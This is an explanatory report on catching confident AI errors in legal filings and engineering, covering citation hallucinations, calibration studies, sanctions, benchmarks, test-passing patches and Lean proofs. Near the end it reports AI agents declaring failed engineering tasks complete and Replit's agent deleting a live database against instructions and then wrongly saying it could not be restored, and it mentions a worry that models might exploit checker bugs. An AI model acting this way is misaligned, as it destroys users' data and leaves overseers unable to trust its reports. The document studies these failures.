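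In a pilot on 1,000 of the questions, GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When no listed holding was correct, it picked one anyway 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91 in those wrong picks. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two other models on the same questions. This is better evidence of poor calibration than the average confidence, which covers only wrong answers.

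Demir then counted every answer with a stated confidence below 0.90 as declining to answer. This cut wrong picks to about the same level as letting a second model veto answers. But the cut-off worked only because Demir knew the right answers and could see where the errors fell. A stated confidence of 0.90 from this model doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right, and wrong picks averaged 0.91, so a cut-off of 0.80 might have let most of them through. To find a good cut-off, a law firm would need passages for which someone had already established that none of the candidate cases fits, and few firms keep such a collection. Demir also doesn't report how many right answers the cut-off withheld.

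The main study asked ten models for an answer but not for a confidence figure. Four were decision models, a new type that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The other six were ordinary language models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results don't show whether longer reasoning would help.

| | Picked a holding when none was correct | Declined when one was correct |
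|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 41% | 10% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 57% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks but declined a quarter of the questions that had a right answer. Accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option worked better. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of passages, while passages sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. For every 100 passages, about ten extra look-ups prevented nine wrong citations, which most lawyers would probably consider worthwhile. The reviewer's full workload would be larger, because Demir's 12.7% excludes passages that had no correct holding.

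Demir chose to include 31% of questions with no right answer, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for real legal research. The models saw only the passage, not the cited case, so the experiment measures how readily a model picks the closest option when none is right, rather than how well it can check a case it has been given.

### Giving the model the whole opinion

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested that second ability. They gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and 3,396 claims about them. A model had written most of the claims in the style of real briefs. The seven models had to judge whether the decision supported each claim, contradicted it or did neither.

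| Share of claims wrongly accepted as supported | Decision contradicts the claim | Decision does not contain the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Average of all seven models | 4.3% | 15.4% |

The models were worse at noticing that something was missing than at spotting a contradiction, like the people who overlooked missing premises in Park and colleagues' experiment. They did worst on claims linking the decision to an earlier case that it never mentions, judging 72% of those correctly.

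The average of 15.4% overstates the problem for most of these models. Without Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, it falls to 9.9%. Some of the "unsupported" claims are also true. One describes an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gives only the section number of the statute, but that section covers exactly this offense, so a lawyer checking the brief would probably accept the claim. On the other hand, Gemini 3 Flash's error rate may be low partly because it apparently wrote the claims.

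A checker also has to find an opinion before reading it. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, then gave models tools for searching the web and CourtListener. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but 59% of its flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, in Anthropic's Claude Code software, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 24% of its flags were false alarms. For both, the share of false alarms would be higher on ordinary briefs, because half of these excerpts contained planted errors.

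GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misstated cases and 52.8% of wrong page references. It did badly on page references largely because the official page numbers for many cases are available only in paid databases. The 83.2% figure probably overstates how well GPT-5 detects misstated cases, because about 60% of them came from a separate set of short case summaries written by models. Since 86% of those summaries were wrong, a checker that distrusted every summary would have scored well.

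Missing records also cause false alarms. Of 132 real citations that CourtListener couldn't match to a case, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as errors, and GPT-5, which looked for other sources, flagged 25%. Liu and colleagues did not test for outdated law, and CourtListener doesn't record whether a case is still valid.

### Research tools built for lawyers

Legal research products search a database of real cases before they answer, which should prevent most fabrication. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that such tools still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. An earlier study that Demir cites found a rate of 58% or more for general-purpose models. Magesh and colleagues first released their results in 2024, so the range is weak evidence of how current versions of those tools perform.

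More recent evidence comes mainly from court records. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated errors. Two entries from April 2026 name products sold to lawyers. One lists LexisNexis's Protégé and involves three fabricated cases. The other lists CoCounsel, from the company behind Westlaw, and involves one fabricated case and one misstated case. Courts usually rely on the lawyer to identify the tool, and the lawyer has a reason to blame the software. In *Farris*, another 2026 case involving CoCounsel, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

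The strongest models make errors that are harder to see. Hicks describes a test of AI-written briefs by Harvey, a legal AI company. The briefs sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, conceded points unnecessarily, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A database can't flag a bad concession, so a lawyer who knows the client's case has to catch it.

Longer reasoning does not reliably prevent confident errors in law. In a 2026 study of legal arguments based on earlier cases, which Demir cites, reasoning models used more computation on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. As in mathematics and chemistry, this may only mean that they wrote more about harder questions. In a 2025 study, researchers told models to stop if the facts gave no basis for an argument, but most of the models wrote one anyway.

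### From the drafter to the judge

The drafter has the first chance to catch an error, and lawyers who miss one often blame a lack of time. The number of errors to catch depends on the model. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive versions of ChatGPT. The share of citations that were fabricated, or that paired one case's name with another's reference, fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o. It then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, the last version tested. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also include more citations in each document and cite less famous cases, which take longer to check.

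Another lawyer on the same side may see a brief too late to catch its errors. In a Delaware case, the court itself discovered that a brief cited authorities that AI had invented. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer based in the area who joins a case with colleagues from elsewhere. He said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

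Training doesn't guarantee a proper check either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm with its own AI policy and more than 200 trained employees. When he learned that his filing quoted passages that did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

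Opposing counsel have the strongest motive to check citations, because exposing a false one can win them the argument. In July 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a brief in which the other side had found two opinions and at least five quotations that did not exist. The lawyer withdrew the passages but never explained how they got into the brief. The judges struck the passages, awarded attorney's fees and referred the lawyer for possible discipline, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026).

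Finding the errors costs the other side money. In New York, a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer responsible for the false citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. He had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money themselves, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Such awards make checking worthwhile even in a small case, but only if they are paid.

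This check disappears if the opponent has no lawyer or also relies on AI. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, describes a case in which both sides used AI and the judge removed the lawyers.

Clerks and judges are then the last readers before a decision, and they have many other cases. They sometimes miss the error or add their own. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in a criminal prosecution involving two fabricated and two misstated cases. Charlotin's database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as AI users. The appeal worked as a final check, but many losing parties never appeal.

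A lawyer's response after someone finds an error affects the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, another federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty in February 2026 and indicated that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have paid less, according to Vaquill. This gives lawyers a reason to admit errors that others have found, but not necessarily to report errors that nobody has noticed.

### Why the count misses so much

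Charlotin's database listed 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Of these, 462 came from the first quarter of the year, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to that date. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. In June, Liu and colleagues had concluded that the number of filings with false citations was growing steadily.

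The decline may be partly an artifact, because many decisions enter the database late. At the end of December 2025, it contained about 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 19, 2026, it contained 939 from before 2026, judging by Demir's totals, so about a quarter of those were missing at the end of 2025. The count fell only 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026, and decisions from the third quarter have had less time to be added.

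Even a complete database would count only errors that someone noticed and a court wrote about:

$$\text{cases counted} = \text{flawed filings} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share discussed in a decision}$$

Suppose courts mention in writing half of the flawed filings that anyone notices. The 376 cases in the third quarter would then imply 940 flawed filings if people notice 80% of them, or 37,600 if they notice 2%. The count is consistent with either. It could also fall while the number of false claims stays the same if better models make up fewer cases but misstate more real ones, because misstated cases are harder to catch. Of the 2,203 entries in October, 933 already involved a real authority that didn't support the claim.

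Dividing the number of documented hallucinations by the number of court cases doesn't show how often AI-assisted filings contain them. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* calculates one documented hallucination per 41,000 US cases since 2023, but acknowledges that this covers only errors that someone caught. The case total also includes cases in which nobody used AI. The database also doesn't show whether lawyers or people representing themselves make mistakes more often. Vaquill counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 for lawyers, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group submitted.

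To estimate how many errors go uncaught, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings. They might find human errors as well, since Liu and colleagues' checker uncovered more than ten human citation errors in briefs that predate ChatGPT.

### Rules on disclosure and checking

Some courts require lawyers to disclose that they used AI, and others require them to confirm that they checked the result. Florida has adopted a rule under which anyone who signs a filing confirms that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule clearly covers fabricated cases and probably covers misstated ones, but it may not cover outdated law, since a lawyer can accurately cite a case that a later court has overturned. Texas has proposed that signers vouch for their citations, quotations and holdings, and California's state bar has proposed a similar duty, according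 to Demir. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it.

Lawyers were already responsible for what they sign, so these rules mostly repeat an existing duty. A reminder when they sign might still help people who represent themselves, many of whom don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. They may also be unable to comply, because citators and some opinions require a subscription.

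Disclosing AI use does little by itself to help a judge find errors. In a summer 2026 survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer trainees said they used AI at work. If nearly every brief carries the same notice, a judge can't use it to decide which citations to check.

There is no good evidence yet that either kind of rule reduces errors. Canadian courts have issued directions requiring disclosure, but they still flagged at least 249 fictitious citations between January 2024 and April 2026, according to National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis*, which describes the problem as getting worse. More people were using AI and more judges were looking for its mistakes, so this doesn't prove that disclosure failed. Nor can the decline in Charlotin's 2026 figures be credited to rules or sanctions with confidence, since the models improved over the same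 period. A new rule could raise the count at first by prompting judges and opponents to check citations they would previously have trusted.

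## How are confident errors caught in engineering?

An engineer can often check a model's answer using only the numbers in it, whereas a lawyer has to find a case before checking what a model wrote about it. A wrong answer about a beam usually conflicts with the laws of physics, and a faulty program often fails when someone runs it. As in law, these checks don't depend on the model's stated confidence. But every check starts from a description of the problem, and if the model got it wrong, the check may confirm the wrong answer.

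### One beam and two mistakes

Take a simply supported beam, which rests on a support at each end and can rotate freely there. It is 6 m long and carries a load of 10 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of a tonne, on every meter. To choose its size, the designer needs the maximum bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam. With load $w$ and length $L$, it occurs at the middle:

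$$M = \frac{wL^2}{8} = \frac{10 \times 6^2}{8} = 45 \text{ kNm}$$

Suppose a model confidently reports 30 kNm because it used $wL^2/12$, the formula for the moment at the ends of a beam whose ends can't rotate. Checking the units doesn't expose the error, since both formulas give kNm. Checking equilibrium does. Each support pushes up with half of the 60 kN total, and the load on the left half of the beam pushes down with 30 kN, centered 1.5 m from the middle. The moment there must be

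$$30 \times 3 - 30 \times 1.5 = 45 \text{ kNm}$$

Now suppose that 4 of the 10 kN/m are the floor's own weight, and the model leaves them out. It applies the right formula to the remaining 6 kN/m and reports 27 kNm. The units are right, the forces balance, and any other program given the same 6 kN/m will also return 27 kNm.

| Check | Wrong formula (30 kNm) | Floor's weight left out (27 kNm) |
|---|---|---|
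| Units | Misses it | Misses it |
| Equilibrium, with the model's load | Catches it | Misses it |
| Simulation, with the model's load | Catches it | Misses it |
| New calculation from the drawings | Catches it | Catches it |

A physical test can miss both errors. With a safety factor of 1.6, a beam sized for 30 kNm holds until 48 kNm, so it passes a test at the real load of 45 kNm with almost no margin left. A beam sized for 27 kNm breaks at about 43 kNm, below the real load, but a tester who uses the model's load figure will apply only 27 kNm and approve it.

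### Structural models that run but are wrong

Engineers usually analyze whole frames of beams and columns with software, and a language model can write the input file. In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They described 20 building frames in words and asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write input files for three analysis programs, ten times per frame and program. They counted a file as correct only if the forces calculated from it matched a reference solution throughout the frame.

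In OpenSees, an open-source program, 51% of GPT-5.2's files ran but only 18% were correct, so about two thirds of the files that ran gave wrong forces. Some had a beam across a bay that was too low to hold it, and others left out points where beams and columns should meet. Gemini 3 Pro's files were correct 79% of the time, and every one that ran was correct. An engineer who learned from using Gemini to trust any file that ran would be wrong about most of the GPT-5.2 files that ran.

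Both models failed every time with the two commercial programs, SAP2000 and ETABS. SAP2000, for example, rejects a file if the title of one table is slightly wrong. This kind of failure is fairly safe because nobody can mistake a file that won't open for a finished analysis.

Geng and colleagues' own system, which divides the work among several smaller models, was correct 98% to 100% of the time in all three programs. It handles only rectangular frames described in a fixed template. The researchers suggest using it to compare results across programs, which engineers already do routinely. But the system writes the files for all three programs from one description of the frame, so if that description contains the wrong load, all three will calculate the same wrong forces.

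Handing the arithmetic to a solver has the same limit. In tests on eight beam problems, *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) found that Llama 3.3 70B seemed to have a general understanding of beams but gave unreliable numbers. The remedy was to have the model write code for the OpenSees solver instead of calculating the answer itself. This prevents calculation errors, but if the model leaves out the weight of a floor, the solver will calculate an answer without it.

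### Designs judged by a simulator

Design tasks have many acceptable answers, so recent benchmarks run each design through a simulator instead of comparing it with an answer key. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) set 101 tasks in nine fields, including structures, robotics and control systems. The best of the 12 models, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the time, and no model passed a task on analog chips.

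The researchers labelled the errors of three models by hand. Missing engineering knowledge and violated constraints together accounted for more than half of the errors. Between a tenth and a fifth came from applying a memorized solution that did not fit the task, such as the wrong beam formula. At most 9% were calculation errors, so checking only the arithmetic would have caught few of the models' mistakes.

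More thinking made little difference. o3 passed 34.4% of the time at its normal setting and 33.6% at high effort, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with thinking than without it. Feedback from the simulator helped much more. On a subset of 71 tasks, o3 reached nearly 60% after ten rounds of seeing its results and trying again. These models are old, but a simulation result still gives a model information that its own chain of thought can't.

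Current models still miss demanding targets. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, November 2026) tested 11 combinations of model and agent software on 26 tasks, mostly designing optical devices such as chips that separate light by wavelength. The agents could test their designs in a simulator a limited number of times. The best three combinations passed only five tasks each (19%). One of them, which used GPT-6 Astra, produced a valid design for all 16 open-ended tasks, but only two of those designs performed well enough. The simulator reported problems with 148 of Astra's trial designs, so automatic checks helped it avoid invalid designs but not weak ones.

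A false claim about a design is more worrying than a missed target. An agent can see from the simulator that its design falls short, so missing a target isn't necessarily a confident error. Gemini 4 Argon called one temperature calibration exact, but the calibration treated each heat source in isolation, while the simulator included the heat that spreads between them. GLM 5.3 Flash found a sign error and calculated the correction, but kept using the old method. It isn't clear how much either mistake affected the final result.

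Momeni and colleagues also warn that a design that passes in simulation may be hard to manufacture or may behave differently in a laboratory. A simulator is itself a model that relies on assumptions.

How people describe a task can matter more than which model they use. *Buildrix* (2026) compared AI agents with the engineers who had originally done the same eight building engineering tasks, and the agents scored close to the engineers. A clear, structured request raised the mean score from 27 to 75, more than changing the model or its reasoning level did. Eight tasks are too few to establish the size of the effect, but an effect is plausible because a structured request that lists every load leaves less for the model to overlook.

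### When a model declares the work complete

None of these benchmarks had models report their confidence. The closest measure is in *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models in professional engineering software at their highest reasoning effort. An agent could end a task by declaring it done or failed, which amounts to a yes-or-no statement of confidence. Programs then reopened the files and measured dimensions, connections and simulation results.

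On a sample of 306 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored highest with 44.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 38.6. Sol had declared the work complete in 87% of its failures, and Opus 5 in 74%. In one failed run, the agent cut a channel into the wrong face of a part, and in another it gave a mounting hole the wrong role. In the final report, the agent said that all requirements were met.

Those percentages cover only failures, so they don't show how often a model is right when it says a task is done. The published scores allow a rough estimate. If the successful runs also ended with a declaration of success, and partial scores count as successes, Sol was wrong in slightly more than half of the tasks it declared complete, and Opus 5 in somewhat less than half.

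Gemini 3.7 Flash reported the task complete in only 40% of its failures, mostly because it ran out of turns first. It was less accurate than the two leaders, but more of its failures were obvious.

Simple checks would have exposed some of the errors. One run entered a load as a pressure when the task required a force, an error that checking the units would have revealed. In another, a drawing lost its scale as it moved between programs. Looking at pictures of the design was less reliable. Gao and colleagues gave three models a tool for viewing images, including renderings of their own work. On tasks without a reference drawing, the tool raised Gemini's score but lowered Sol's from 48.1 to 41.5. A picture can show that a hole exists, but detecting that it is 2 mm too shallow requires measurement.

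The low scores are partly due to trouble with the software rather than with engineering. All 28 runs failed on four projects that required a fixed sequence of programs. When the models could choose their own tools for the same projects, 13 of 28 runs succeeded.

### Code that passes its tests

Software is the quickest engineering work to check, since a developer can run thousands of tests in minutes. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems reported in Python projects. A model's fix, called a patch, counts as correct if it passes tests that the model has not seen.

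In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8's patches passed the tests on 85.0% of 500 tasks. They then audited these patches by having other models try to write new tests that the developers' own fix passed but the patch failed. Only 58.2% of the tasks had a patch that also passed the audit. The paper describes the 26.8-point difference as a share of the passing patches, but it is a share of all 500 tasks. The audit rejected 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 32%.

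Some of those 134 patches may be correct, because two good fixes can behave differently in cases that nobody specified. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, describes an audit of 877 patches that had passed. Of these, 68 (8%) failed when the auditors ran all the developers' available tests. Another 215 behaved differently from the developers' fix, which brings the total to 32% again. But when people examined 77 patches with suspicious differences, they judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and couldn't decide on the other 51. At least 8% of the passing patches were therefore wrong, and the true share could be several times higher.

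*UTBoost* (2025) reports a rate of 15.7%, but only among patches for 26 tasks with weak tests. The rate across all tasks in that study would be lower.

According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), tests accept wrong code for two reasons. Some tests never run the part of the program that the patch affects, and others run it without checking what matters. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change a function that makes text safe to display. The developers' tests checked only that function's output, so a patch could pass even though it broke another function that turns web addresses into links.

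Tests written by the same model can also repeat its mistakes. Suppose a model writes a program for simply supported beams with the wrong formula, $wL^2/12$, then writes a test that expects 30 kNm for the beam above. The test would catch a typing error in the formula, but here the program passes because the expected answer comes from the same wrong formula.

Ma and colleagues provide some evidence for this, though with formal specifications instead of tests. A formal specification states exactly what a program must do, so that software can prove whether the program does it. When Opus 4.8 wrote its own specification and checked its code against it, it solved 84–86% of the tasks, no better than the original 85%. With a correct specification from the researchers, it solved 94–96%. Some of that gain came from learning which parts of the program to change, but most of it remained in a comparison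 with a version given only that information.

Only 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit. The faulty ones usually described some of the required behavior correctly but left out the rest. Specifications were faulty in 92% of the cases where the patch failed, compared with 51% where it passed. This could be because the same misunderstanding affected both the specification and the patch, or because the model made unrelated mistakes in each when the task was difficult.

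Developers can also check the quality of the tests themselves. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) runs model-written tests on several right and wrong patches for the same problem, since a good set of tests should accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. A company can similarly add faults to a working program and count how many its tests detect. To catch misunderstandings, it helps more to have someone else write the expected results from the original request before seeing the code.

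### A proof that requires no trust in the model

The strictest check is a formal proof. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks every step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, has about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

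The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four conditions for verifying a proof in Lean. The formal statement must match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, the code must compile, it must prove exactly that statement, and proof checkers must accept every step. Computers can check the last three. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no hidden assumptions.

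Proof checkers can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner has not seen a model try this without being told to. Breitner had just built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and this checker accepted Alpöge's proof.

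So no one has to trust Claude, or even understand its argument. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's attempt to explain the proof in ordinary mathematics was 265 pages long and still left thirteen steps unproved.

People still have to check the formal statement. Here that was fairly easy because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library, and experts had examined it carefully. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly, so the model could not have made the problem easier by rewording it, as it can when it writes its own tests.

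Other statements are easier to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ makes the statement false. That mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because a proof of it will pass every check.

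A reader can also assume that a proof covers more than it does. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, that code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees checked code could easily think so. Some statements are also very long. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

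Engineering specifications have the same problem, and no library of vetted statements covers most of them. A Lean proof that a beam with fixed ends has an end moment of $wL^2/12$ would be valid, but an engineer who used that result for a beam that rests freely on its supports would choose the wrong size. A proof also cannot establish that the drawings list every load or that the steel is as strong as its certificate states.

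### The engineer who signs

Someone therefore has to take responsibility for the description of the problem, and for many public works that person is a licensed engineer. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) *Policy Statement 573* (2024) holds that AI "cannot be held accountable" and can't replace an engineer's training, experience and judgment. An ASCE ethics column (2025) adds that AI may tempt engineers to take on work beyond their competence. This is a serious risk for checking, because an engineer who couldn't have done the calculation is unlikely to notice the wrong formula.

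The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), another US body, wants a licensed engineer to be in "responsible charge" of engineering work. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* explains this as direct control and personal supervision from conception to completion. By that standard, reading and signing a finished AI design is not enough. The requirement would help catch the beam error, because an engineer who worked out the loads would notice that the floor's weight was missing, while one who saw only the final calculation would find nothing wrong.

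The Ontario Society of Professional Engineers (OSPE, 2026) also describes a requirement for a "human in the loop" when a professional signs off on work. Engineers remain responsible for quality whether or not they used AI, according to HPAC Engineering's *ACEC Research* (2026). In the United States, the National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA) offers firms a sample AI policy.

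These statements establish who is responsible but give little guidance on how to check an AI's work. NSPE's October 2026 event, *AI and the Licensed Engineer*, featured a working group that was still gathering views on risks and gaps in current practice. NSPE also wants people who develop or deploy AI that directly affects public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Such a rule would cover the companies that make the tools but would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model that an engineer happens to use for a beam calculation.

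Some countries also require an independent check. In the United Kingdom, a separate organization has to check the design of the most complex highway structures, and in Germany, independent engineers review the structural calculations for many larger buildings. This can catch both beam errors if the checkers work from the drawings rather than the designer's list of loads. It catches less if the designer and the checkers use similar models, since models often make the same errors.

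Engineers learned to distrust confident calculations long before language models existed. In 1991, the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank during a test before it entered service. The computer analysis had underestimated the shear stresses in part of the structure by 47%, so the walls were too weak. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 m, close to the 65 m at which the base had failed.

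In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database despite instructions not to change anything. The agent then told him the data could not be restored. He tried restoring it anyway and succeeded, so in this case a simple test exposed the confident error.

It is harder to establish whether any structure has failed because an engineer trusted a language model. An investigation can take years and may not reveal which tools the designer used. Safety factors can also hide an error, so the beam sized for 27 kNm could stand for decades until the floor first carried its full load.
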